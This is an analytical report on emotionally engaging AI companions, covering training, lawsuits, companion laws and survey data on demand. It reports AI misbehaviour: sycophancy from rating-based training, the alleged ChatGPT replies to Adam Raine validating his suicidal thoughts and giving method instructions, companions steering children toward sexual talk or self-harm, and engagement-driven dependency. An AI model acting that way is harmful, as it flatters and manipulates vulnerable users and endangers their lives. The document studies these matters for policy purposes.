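# Emotionally engaging AI companions: user demand and the regulation of human-like design

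## AI companions and how they came to be regulated

AI companions are chatbots that companies design or market for a continuing emotional relationship with the user, as friend, partner or confidant. Replika and Character.AI are two of the best known. In *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Negreiro and Anaç (2026) describe systems whose conversations closely resemble human relationships and to which users can become strongly attached. Many people also confide in general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. Since late 2025, New York, California and China have brought rules for AI companions into force, and the European Union is considering rules too.

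Suppose a user opens a companion app after three days away and finds the message "I missed you." The user enjoys it, and the company profits because a user who feels missed has a reason to come back and perhaps to pay. On any ordinary reading the message is false, because the model produces text only when prompted and does not wait in between. A legislator might want to forbid the message, require a reminder that no person wrote it, or hold the company responsible if the user can no longer do without the app. Each of these measures would also take away or spoil something that the user, often an adult, has chosen.

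### How a chatbot gets its manner

Today's chatbots run on large language models, programs that calculate how likely each possible word or word fragment is to come next in a text. The model writes by picking one, adding it to the text and calculating again. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text until its predictions are good. At this stage it can continue a love letter or a repair manual equally well, but it has no consistent manner and may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

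The manner comes largely from a later stage, in which people rate replies. In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater sees two replies to the same message and marks the better one. The developer collects a large number of these comparisons and uses them to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives any reply a score r. The scores have to reproduce the raters' choices, commonly by this rule:

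P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two replies have equal scores, raters are equally likely to pick either one. If reply A scores one point higher, raters pick it about 73% of the time. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies earn higher scores. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the original model, because maximizing the score without limit tends to produce high-scoring text that reads badly.

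Training on human ratings can make a chatbot warm even if nobody instructs it to be. If raters prefer replies that sound friendly or agree with them, they score those replies higher, and the chatbot shifts that way. Raters usually judge a reply within minutes of reading it, so their ratings don't measure whether six months of such replies would be good for someone. One known result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user rather than be accurate or give good advice. Using ratings from the public as well as from paid raters can make the problem worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because its replies had become plainly sycophantic. OpenAI partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

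A companion app adds a character and memory to a model of this kind. The company or the user writes a description of the character, with a name, a temperament and perhaps a past, and the software places it at the start of every conversation. Cross-session memory, the use of what a user said in earlier conversations, lets the character ask, for example, about a job interview the user had mentioned. Replika gives each user one lasting character, whose name and appearance the user chooses. Character.AI offers a large library of characters, most of them written by other users and many borrowed from fiction.

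ChatGPT comes with no life story, but its training favours attentive and encouraging replies, it can draw on earlier conversations, and it is available at any hour. Users can therefore make it a companion even if OpenAI has never advertised it as one.

### From ELIZA to the companion apps

People confided in chatbots long before language models existed. The first chatbot was ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum developed at MIT between 1964 and 1966, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. It did not understand what people typed, and Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, was careful to show how little it did. The program scanned a typed sentence for keywords, some of which outranked others. For each keyword, it had templates that split the sentence into parts and rules for reassembling them as a reply. For example, a template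 could pick out "I am" in "I am very unhappy these days", keep the rest without analyzing it, and return "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" When the program found no keyword, it printed an empty remark or returned to something from earlier in the conversation.

The best-known set of rules, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns a patient's own words back. Weizenbaum chose the role because a therapist can pose as knowing almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a purpose in asking. Weizenbaum pointed out that the speaker supplies this assumption, and that it preserves the speaker's "sense of being heard and understood". This tendency to credit a machine with human traits, such as feelings or intentions, is now called anthropomorphism.

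The famous case involved Weizenbaum's secretary. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) recalled that she had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine. One day she asked to try it, and after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room.

In 1967 he told the story as evidence of how well the program kept up its illusion, though popular retellings treat it as the moment he became alarmed. He wrote that one of DOCTOR's main aims was to keep the conversation going, even if that meant hiding the program's misunderstandings, but he thought later work should reveal them. His alarm grew with time. In a 1976 book he argued that people should never leave important decisions to computers, which lack compassion and wisdom. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* suggests that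 people now remember him best for the warnings he gave throughout the rest of his life.

Weizenbaum had no commercial reason to keep people typing, but the companies that came later did. Luka, a San Francisco company, released Replika in 2017 as a friend to talk to. Character.AI, founded by Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had built chatbots at Google, opened to the public in 2022. In May 2026, Negreiro and Anaç reported that use of companions had risen sharply, particularly among the young, and that some companions had drawn children into sexualised conversations or prompted them towards self-harm.

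### The lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation on Character.AI, much of it with a character modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in federal court that October. She alleged that the company had built chatbots that passed for real people, including a therapist and a lover, and had offered them to children without adequate safeguards. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices under Florida law (*In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, 2025). The defendants were Character Technologies, which runs the app; its two founders; Google; and Google's parent company, Alphabet.

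In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go forward. The company had argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech, but Conway declined to accept that at such an early stage. Accounts differ on whether she also ruled that the chatbot was a "product", which matters because under strict product liability a manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The 2025 headline reports that she did, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open when the claims of defective design and failure to warn went ahead. Both readings have some basis, because Conway treated the app as a product so far as Garcia attacked its design and not the ideas in its output, but a ruling at that stage decides only which claims may proceed. The Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers acted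 for Garcia, thought it especially notable that the founders had to remain defendants.

In January 2026, news outlets reported that Character Technologies and Google had agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. Garcia's case thus ended before a judge or jury decided whether the app's design contributed to her son's death.

Raine v. OpenAI concerns a general-purpose assistant, ChatGPT. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and on 26 August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports claims of wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. The plaintiffs' own press release, Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), summarizes the allegations. Adam first used ChatGPT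 for schoolwork. The family alleges that it became his confidant over several months, that OpenAI had designed GPT-4o to engage users above all else, and that the model validated even his most negative thoughts. One reply told him that he did not owe his parents survival. The family says ChatGPT gave him detailed practical instructions on the night he died.

Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* adds that ChatGPT's messages mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam's did, and that it kept prompting him with follow-up questions while the self-harm flags on his account rose tenfold. The Center advised the family's lawyers, so both accounts come from the family's side. On the day the suit was filed, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve. In its formal answer that November, it denied responsibility, stating that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help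 more than 100 times and that he had broken the terms of use.

The Raine case is still pending. According to Mondaq, the court has yet to decide whether OpenAI owed Adam a legal duty, whether the product was defective and whether a defect caused his death. The delay is partly because a judge granted a petition in early 2026 to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and, as MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported, put them on hold until a trial judge took over. The suits now proceed together in San Francisco as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. All of them allege that GPT-4o is a defective product, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*.

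The public debate has centred on teenagers, but the lawsuits also involve adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the motion for coordination, which discussed eight suits. Five of them concerned deaths, and two of those five involved minors, Adam Raine and a 17-year-old. A rule that protects only children would not have covered the people in the other three, who were 23, 26 and 48.

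Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states, including Arizona, Iowa and Nebraska, filed coordinated suits on 14 October. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) read the main charge as a conventional one, that the company promised safety it did not deliver. But the eight states also cite the sycophancy of some OpenAI models and their mimicry of human emotion as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users, raise engagement and build dependency. With this argument, the states are challenging the chatbot's manner as well as particular dangerous replies.

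### The main legal steps

The parents took their case to legislators too. Garcia and Adam's father, Matthew Raine, both testified before a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025, and Garcia campaigned for California's bill. New York had moved earlier, passing its first companion law with the state budget in May 2025, three months before the Raines sued. The main steps since then are these:

- November 2025: New York's first companion law takes effect, with duties to remind users that they are talking to a machine and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts.
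- January 2026: California's SB 243 takes effect, with similar duties and extra ones towards minors.
- July 2026: China's measures on human-like AI services take effect, and extend to users' emotional dependence.
- September 2026: the European Commission proposes the KIDS Act, which is not yet law.
- October 2026: New York's governor signs a second companion law, which comes into force in January 2027.

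The EU currently has no law specifically about AI companions. Negreiro and Anaç name three general laws that may apply: the AI Act, the Digital Services Act (which governs online platforms), and the General Data Protection Regulation.

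## What makes a chatbot human-like, and which products the laws cover

Anthropomorphism, which is something the user does, differs from human-like design, which is a property of the product. Weizenbaum's secretary wanted privacy with a program that only rearranged her own sentences, so nearly everything human in that exchange came from her. A language model supplies far more of the human-like content itself. Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, argue that people mostly projected human qualities onto earlier machines, while today's chatbots produce wording that encourages them to do so.

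A product can have human-like features without users attributing human qualities to it, as when drivers follow a navigation system with a pleasant human voice but don't think it has feelings. Users also sometimes perceive a feature that is missing. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), British adults talked to warmer or colder versions of one model for a month. Among participants whose chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations, those with a warmer version rated its personalization about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale than those with a colder version.

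Users also differ in what they believe about AI companions. *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) reports a survey of 1,009 British teenagers who use them. Of these, 77% knew that AI cannot feel, but 56% believed that it can genuinely think. A law can change the product but has much less influence over how users interpret it. Several legal definitions of a companion nevertheless combine what the product is like with how users interpret it.

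### Kinds of human-like feature

Human-like features fall into roughly four groups:

- Interface: a name, a face or a voice.
- Claims about itself: statements that the chatbot has emotions, opinions, a body or a past.
- Acts that build a relationship: confiding in the user, showing concern, or bringing up something the user said last week.
- Conversational manner: warmth, politeness, humour and encouragement.

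Some messages belong to more than one group. "I missed you" claims an emotion and also implies a bond with the user. Cross-session memory is harder to classify because a chatbot can use it for convenience, such as recalling a user's preferred programming language, or to express concern, such as asking how a funeral went.

Some features that make AI companions attractive are not human-like. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique, a law clinic, and BEUC, a European consumer organisation, identify companions by their memory, mirroring of emotion, anthropomorphic design and constant availability. No human friend is constantly available, so a rule that dealt only with human-like features would not cover constant availability.

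Kirk and colleagues use a narrower concept, relationship-seeking behaviour. It combines human-like cues (personality, humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience) with relationship-building acts (gradual self-disclosure, signs of personal investment in the user). An assistant that is polite, or that has a name and a synthetic voice, can still score low on this.

Karami and colleagues cast their net much wider. They read 1,000 randomly chosen ChatGPT replies from a public collection of conversations and another 1,000 containing words such as "I", "you" and "we". They then wrote 100 prompts meant to draw out human-like answers and ran them on several OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4o. Two researchers coded the replies and arrived at 17 behaviours, which the team grouped into five categories:

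| Category | Behaviours it includes | Example from a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating inner experience | Reasoning, references to thinking or to a body, moral judgement | "I think the prompt…" |
| Social relational framing | Building rapport, steering the conversation, etiquette | "I apologize for the confusion" |
| Autonomy and agency | Making decisions, stating intentions, claiming rights or limits | "I need to approach this with care" |
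| Identity | Self-reference, awareness, a personal style, a service role | "I also have my own style of interpretation" |
| Emotion and affect | Enthusiasm, empathy, emotional framing | "Glad you enjoyed it!" |

The team acknowledges that its coding counted a wide range of language as human-like. A reply about a website error that began "I see" counted as hinting at a body, because seeing requires eyes. Even "As an AI language model" counted as human-like because it is self-reference, although developers train models to use such phrases to remind people that they are talking to software. By this standard, it would be hard to write a courteous first-person answer that is not human-like in some respect.

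The taxonomy doesn't show how common each behaviour is, and the models are now old. Some prompts also asked for the behaviour they produced, such as one that cast the model as a child on Christmas morning. Still, the replies show that a chatbot can use both a disclaimer and human-like wording in one conversation, and that role-play was especially effective at bypassing the disclaimers. Karami and colleagues also describe an "empathy paradox", in which the sympathetic replies that some users value most are also the most likely to create misplaced trust.

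Five categories based on what a sentence implies are of limited use to a legislator, because a rule has to separate claims that a user might believe and act on from habits of speech. The inner experience category includes both "I think the prompt is too long", which would mislead hardly anyone, and a vivid account of what understanding feels like.

### The trend in general-purpose models

Assistants are acquiring more of the features that once set companions apart. Kirk and colleagues gave the same 100 prompts to 100 language models released from 2023 to 2025 by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other developers, and collected one reply to each prompt from each model. The language model GPT-4.1 scored every reply from 1 to 10 against a written description of relationship-seeking behaviour. Scores rose by an estimated 0.95 points per year of release date (95% confidence interval 0.69 to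 1.21), in a regression that allowed for consistent differences between models and between prompts.

That is a large change on a nine-point scale. However, the prompts came from a set the team built to contrast relationship-seeking replies with relationship-avoiding ones. They show how a model responds when a prompt invites a relationship-seeking reply, but give little indication of how often that happens in tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet. A single reply also can't capture self-disclosure that builds up over weeks.

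Another limitation is that a language model, GPT-4.1, marked the other models. Separately, 297 people judged versions of Meta's Llama model that the team had adjusted to be more or less relationship-seeking, and their ratings rose in line with the adjustment. This supports the idea that people and the researchers mean the same thing by "relationship-seeking", but it doesn't verify GPT-4.1's marks for the other 99 or so models. The data also end in 2025, so they don't cover whether the rise has continued.

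As the team made Llama warmer, its score on sycophancy tests also rose, from about 37% at the coldest setting in this test to 89% at the warmest. This matters for regulation because most lists of features separate warmth from flattery, but a developer who reduces one may well change the other.

### The legal definitions

The California Legislature's *CA SB243* defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The definition also mentions anthropomorphic features and the ability to sustain a relationship over several interactions.

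The most important words in California's definition are "capable of". Negreiro and Anaç define companions by what they are designed for, but California defines them by what they can do, so a company can't avoid the law by advertising its product as a work tool. If Karami and colleagues are even partly right, the reference to anthropomorphic features excludes almost nothing. Coverage then depends on the terms "social needs" and "relationship", and whether a product meets either one depends heavily on the user.

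VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter, in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, consider California's definition broad enough to cover systems with seemingly innocuous purposes. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* compares it with New York's first companion law, which refers to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history and start unsolicited exchanges. California's definition is slightly broader because it requires neither. Its exemptions include customer service bots, some video game characters and some smart speakers.

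New York's second law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), is much broader. It applies to any generative AI system with a natural-language interface, written or spoken, that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". Unlike California's definition, this one does not mention human-likeness, social needs or a relationship. The law calls such a system a "covered AI companion", although most of the products it covers are not companions in ordinary English. It states that the term includes AI companions in the older sense but is not limited to them.

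The law exempts a bot that a company offers solely for customer service, or solely for research, technical assistance or efficiency improvements, but only if the bot cannot respond on other topics. It also exempts systems that a business uses internally. The law restricts what a covered system may do with users whom the provider has not established to be adults.

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states with companion bot laws by September 2026, before New York's governor signed that state's second one. Most of the twelve laws cover only bots that have anthropomorphic features and sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. But the laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction" by text, audio or video. Every law except Hawaii's exempts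 business uses or other narrow functions, such as a limited feature of a video game.

China's measures apply to services that simulate a person's personality, ways of thinking and style of communication to provide ongoing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The measures exclude services without such interaction, and give customer service, knowledge questions, work assistants, education and scientific research as examples.

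It is unclear whether the rules cover a work assistant that provides ongoing emotional interaction. The examples could mean that certain product types are always exempt, or that they are exempt only if they don't provide such interaction. The second reading fits better with another provision, which requires a safety assessment when a provider adds human-like interaction features to an existing service. The rules can therefore come to cover a general-purpose product when it gains a new feature.

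The European Commission's proposed KIDS Act names two categories, AI companions and general conversational chatbots. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) writes that the border between them is hard to predict but matters little legally, because both carry the same duties when minors can use the product. Providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependence. This is difficult to define because, as Roeingh points out, a consistently empathic chatbot can feel like a friend without ever calling itself one. The Act is intended to apply widely. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that chatbots and assistants could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

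### Four test cases

The table compares how the laws would apply to four products: a homework helper that responds to a wrong answer with "I know this one is frustrating", a pirate captain on a role-play app, a voice assistant with a woman's name, and ChatGPT used by someone who confides in it every night. The entries follow the most natural reading of each text, but a court or regulator could disagree.

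| | California | New York's second law | Colorado and the four similar states | China | EU proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework helper | Probably not | Yes, unless confined to an exempt purpose | Yes, unless an exception applies | No | Probably, if it converses freely |
| Role-play character | Yes, outside limited video games | Yes | Yes, outside limited video games | Yes, if the emotional interaction is ongoing | Yes, if minors can use it |
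| Named voice assistant | Usually not, if it is a smart speaker | Yes, if it runs on generative AI | Yes, unless an exception applies | No, if it only does tasks | Probably, if it converses freely |
| ChatGPT as nightly confidant | Probably | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes, if minors can use it |

The homework helper has a human-like manner but little else that is human-like. It does not claim to have a life of its own, and one sympathetic remark hardly meets a child's social needs. New York's law still covers it if it runs on generative AI and can carry on a conversation. Its provider could try to claim the exemption for research or technical assistance, but would have to argue that tutoring qualifies and make the tutor unable to discuss anything else. This creates an awkward incentive to restrict the tutor, because an exempt one might only refuse to answer a child who types that her grandmother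 has died, while a covered one would respond with sympathy.

The pirate captain makes the most extravagant claims about himself, including that he has a ship and a dead brother, but he may be the least deceptive character because the user asked for fiction. None of the definitions discussed here depends on whether the user believes the character. California's definition depends on whether the captain can sustain a relationship, which he can on a companion app. If he appears in a video game, California's game exemption applies only while his replies are limited to the game and avoid subjects such as mental health. New York's second law has no exemption for games.

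A voice assistant's human-like features are mostly in its interface. Its name and voice have almost no bearing on whether the law covers it, though many people would mention them first if asked what makes a machine seem human. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature records that amendments exempted smart speakers and video games, and that the bill lost some support because of changes to it. The speaker exemption doesn't extend to a device that sustains a relationship or tends to draw emotional responses from its user, so an assistant can lose the exemption when the company replaces its old command system with a more conversational language model. The same upgrade would also matter in New York, where the law covers only generative AI.

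ChatGPT is hard to classify because people use the same product in very different ways. One customer asks it for recipes and another tells it every night about a failing marriage. California's "capable of" wording resolves this, since the capacity is there in both conversations, but it also makes the recipe user a companion user in law. The Chinese rules would probably not apply to ChatGPT, because OpenAI does not offer it in mainland China and Latham & Watkins think the measures are unlikely to extend to providers abroad. For Chinese assistants such as ByteDance's Doubao, whether confiding in them counts as ongoing emotional interaction may depend on whether regulators look at the service's purpose or at how people use it.

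### Drawing the line narrowly or broadly

A definition limited to products sold as companions would miss most emotional use of AI. Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year. Of these users, 68% had used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, and 5% had used a product designed for companionship.

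In June 2026 the British government announced a ban on "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s and promised to restrict "similar intimate functionalities" on other chatbots. McStay argues that romance is the wrong target. In a 2025 survey that McStay ran with Vian Bakir, 79% of the 1,279 teenagers screened, aged 13 to 18, had used an AI companion. Of those users, 78% reported using ChatGPT, and just over half had confided something serious at least once. Their most common reason for using AI companions was to get advice, while romance and sex came last, at around 5%.

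The 79% figure depends on counting ChatGPT as a companion, so it can't be used to show that ChatGPT is one. The finding that many teenagers confide in ChatGPT doesn't depend on that label. However, the figures measure use, and a rarer use could still do more harm per person. McStay's own numbers include a 7% minority who were withdrawing into these relationships, a small share that still amounts to many children. It is also somewhat unfair to treat the British plan as only about romance, because the second half of the announcement extends to assistants. Much depends on the meaning of "intimate functionality", which nobody has yet defined.

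McStay concedes that this is difficult. If the term means sexual role-play, it leaves out chatbots used as confidants. If it means emotional support, Parliament has to define empathic design in a statute, and a well-funded developer can argue that its product falls just outside the definition. McStay's answer is a technical standard, IEEE 7014.1-2026, from a working group that McStay chaired. The standard distinguishes weak empathy, which detects and responds to emotion without feeling anything, from strong empathy, the human kind. "Emulated empathy" is weak empathy made to look like strong empathy, and McStay proposes regulating this.

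This usefully identifies a feature instead of a type of app. But McStay finds that feature in every general-purpose assistant tuned to sound warm, so a coverage test based on it would be about as broad as New York's. The trend that Kirk and colleagues measured also broadens coverage, because each warmer generation of assistants brings more ordinary tools within any definition based on human-like features.

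Legislators could try to define coverage by use, so that an assistant counts as a companion only for people who treat it as one. Providers would then have to identify those people by analysing the conversations that users most want to keep private. New York and the Commission have avoided this by covering nearly every chatbot that converses freely and limiting what the duties require instead. A homework helper can therefore be a "covered AI companion" in New York, and the effect on its provider depends on which outputs the law forbids.

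## Why people want supportive, human-like AI

Kirk and colleagues surveyed British adults and found that a third had turned to AI for company or support in the previous year. Most of that third did so less than once a week, while 8% of the whole sample did so weekly and 4% daily. Younger people were more likely to use AI this way, and heavy users of AI were 11 times more likely than others.

The sample matched the UK census on age, gender and race, but Kirk and colleagues recruited it through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The study involved talking to a chatbot every weekday for a month, so people who dislike chatbots had little reason to sign up. The share among all British adults may therefore be lower.

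### Why the figures differ

Shares in other surveys range from 4% to 72%. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a study of young people in 16 countries by the polling company Gallup and the Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab. *AI as a secret confidant* (O'Sullivan, 2026) relays Pew Research Center figures for American adults, and *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) reports Elon University's own survey of American adults.

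The figures for American children come mainly from Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety online. It published *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), followed by a broader survey, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 schoolchildren, and NPR reported the results in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026).

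| Survey | People | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% |
| Pew, in O'Sullivan | US adults | Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Pew, in O'Sullivan | US adults | Company | 4% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | US adult internet users | Any of seven purposes, including entertainment, in the past six months | 27% |
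| Gallup, in Gault | Over 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 | Use as a companion | 33% |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | US 13- to 17-year-olds | Any use of an AI companion, ever | 72% |
| Common Sense Media, 2026 | US 9- to 17-year-olds who use AI | Discussing feelings or personal problems, ever | 37% |
| JED Foundation, in NPR | US 9- to 17-year-olds | Schoolwork, and also companionship or use when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed | Nearly two-thirds |

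Much of the spread in these estimates comes from how the questions were worded. Elon's 27% includes people who had used a chatbot only to amuse themselves, and two-thirds of this group had used one for entertainment. Only 20% of the group had sought companionship when lonely. That is about 5% of adult internet users, close to Pew's 4%. The wording can also change who looks like the typical user. Men outnumber women in Elon's broad group, while Pew found women slightly more likely to seek emotional support or advice.

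The JED figure is high partly because it covers any use under stress. McKenzie Craig, a 17-year-old in Massachusetts, told NPR that when she has too many tasks, she asks a chatbot to help her prioritize them. By JED's wording, she uses AI when overwhelmed, although she wants a to-do list from it.

The share of young people who have ever used AI companions or discussed their feelings with AI is also much larger than the share who do so regularly. Of the teenagers in the 2025 survey, 52% used AI companions at least a few times a month and 13% used them daily, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*. In the 2026 survey, 5% of the children who used AI discussed their feelings with it every day. Including children who never use AI, about 32% of the whole sample had ever discussed their feelings with it and about 4% did so daily. These shares are very close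 to those for British adults, though the questions were different.

The Youth AI Safety Institute, which Common Sense Media runs, published the most recent figures in *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). More than a third of 9-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion. Because these figures combine companions with ordinary chatbots, they mostly show how early children start using the technology. The survey from earlier in 2026 is more informative about confiding. Among AI users, 29% of those aged 9 to 12 had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 48% of those aged 16 and 17.

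### What users are looking for

Lonely children are more likely than others to confide in AI, though many children who aren't lonely also do. In the 2026 survey by Common Sense Media, 45% of AI users who felt lonely at least some of the time had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 31% of those who rarely or never felt lonely.

Gallup also found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a friend, but could not tell which came first. Most companion users in the survey still had a strong in-person friendship, contrary to the common picture of someone with nobody else to talk to. About 93% of all respondents had at least one such friendship, so even if everyone in the remaining 7% had an AI companion, nearly four-fifths of companion users would have a close friend offline.

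Many users value a chatbot because it is not a person. In Elon's group, 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people. They wrote to the researchers about sexual desires, shame over their parenting and quarrels with a boyfriend. One respondent with bipolar disorder described telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts while hiding them from family, to avoid worrying anyone, and from a therapist, for fear of being forced into hospital. The chatbot appealed to this person because it could not intervene, but that also makes it dangerous to confide in it instead of the therapist.

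Young people give similar reasons. YPulse's *Gen Z’s loneliness crisis is driving many to lean on AI chatbots* (2026) cites data showing that 21% of English 11- to 18-year-olds found AI easier to talk to than a real person. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports on an 11-country survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, in which most young people with an AI companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. A researcher at the Rithm Project, which studies young people's relationships, told The 74 that young people do not feel free to be their unfiltered selves. One girl told her that people now go to prom to look good in a photograph, eat and leave.

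A chatbot is also available at any hour, including for worries most people wouldn't book a therapist to discuss, and it will keep answering the same question after most friends would have stopped. Arjun Sharda, who is 15, told NPR that he was so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK.

For more serious problems, therapy is often too expensive or unavailable. More than 100 million Americans live in areas that the federal government classifies as short of mental health professionals. Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist at Dartmouth who helped develop the therapy chatbot Therabot, argues that there will never be enough clinicians to meet the need. He estimates that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. This shortage is a strong argument for chatbots that clinicians design and test.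 It is an argument for ChatGPT or Replika only if they also help people, and it is unclear how many of their users looked for a therapist first.

Some people use AI to get along better with other people rather than to replace human contact. Among young AI users, 40% had practised conversations or social skills with AI, slightly more than had discussed their feelings with it. The share was 47% among those who found it hard to make friends. In Elon's group, 17% had role-played situations they might face. One autistic respondent used AI to interpret conversations and plan replies, and another person asked it how to communicate with a nine-year-old grandson.

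Romance is less common, but 9% of Elon's group had used AI for romantic chat. That is about 2% of American adult internet users, or several million people. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded Replika, said in 2024 that marrying a chatbot would be all right if it made the person happier in the long run. Users can hardly know that in advance, and Kuyda had a commercial interest in saying so. Interest in fiction is harder to measure, but 8% of Elon's group had recently used Character.AI, where many of the characters come from stories.

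Older people use AI socially much less than younger adults. Elon University classed 14% of internet users aged 65 and over as AI companion users, compared with 38% of those aged 30 to 49. Public agencies have nevertheless taken an interest in AI companions for older people. In 2022, New York's Office for the Aging began giving isolated older residents ElliQ, a tabletop robot that starts conversations on its own. The programme is evidence that officials saw a need, but it doesn't show that many older people would have chosen such a device themselves.

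### Four meanings of demand

Most of these surveys measure use, which is an imperfect guide to what people want. "Demand" for a companion can mean that users enjoy the conversation, want to return to it, approve of their use on reflection, or would pay for it. Some of these can be true without the others, just as a smoker may crave a cigarette without enjoying it much and wish they had never started.

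Enjoyment is the easiest reason to measure. In a study by Kirk and colleagues, participants rated the chatbot after each conversation, scoring warmer versions about 7 points higher than colder ones for being engaging and 5 points higher for being likeable, on 100-point scales. Children seem less enthusiastic about AI in general. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that only 11% of teenage users and 15% of users aged 9 to 12 enjoyed it "a lot". The gap between use and enjoyment was wider for AI than for any other screen medium in the survey. But homework help probably lowers these figures, so they are weak evidence of how much children enjoy companions.

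In the British trial, the warmer versions made users want to return more than the colder ones did, even as their advantage in enjoyment shrank. They were 11 points more engaging than the colder versions in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Their users also reported more sadness when each week's conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. At the end, they were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than users of the colder versions.

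So the trial created some of the demand it measured, which weakens the argument that companies merely supply what people already want. The new demand isn't necessarily bad, since people also learn to want music or exercise by trying them. Whether it is bad depends on whether using the AI improves their lives and whether they would endorse that use on reflection.

Approval on reflection is the hardest to find in the surveys, though a few questions come close to measuring it. When Elon's researchers asked AI companion users whom they would rather talk to, 59% chose friends or family, 11% chose AI, and 27% valued both about equally. Similarly, only 5% of the children in Common Sense Media's 2026 survey would take their feelings to a chatbot first, though the share was 16% among the least happy. Both groups ranked AI below people, but someone who is upset at 3 a.m. may have only a chatbot to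 talk to.

Elon's respondents also had doubts about their chatbots. 35% found that their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much, and 20% had asked AI whether their use was healthy or dependent. Still, 24% would greatly miss talking to AI about personal matters, and another 40% would miss it a bit. Missing these conversations is closer to wanting them back than to approving of them, so a better test would be to ask users some months later whether they were glad they had spent the time.

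Willingness to pay gets little attention in these studies. Kirk and colleagues asked the 297 people in their preliminary study what they would pay for a month's access, on a scale from £0 to £30. Actual subscriptions are better evidence, because these prices were hypothetical. Prevalence figures don't show willingness to pay, because most people who use AI for support use assistants such as ChatGPT, which have free versions.

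### Human-like features or support?

Some people may want a chatbot's support and merely tolerate its personality, while others may like the personality itself. One of Elon's respondents would gladly switch to a better tool with "zero emotional response", and another called ChatGPT "Bestie".

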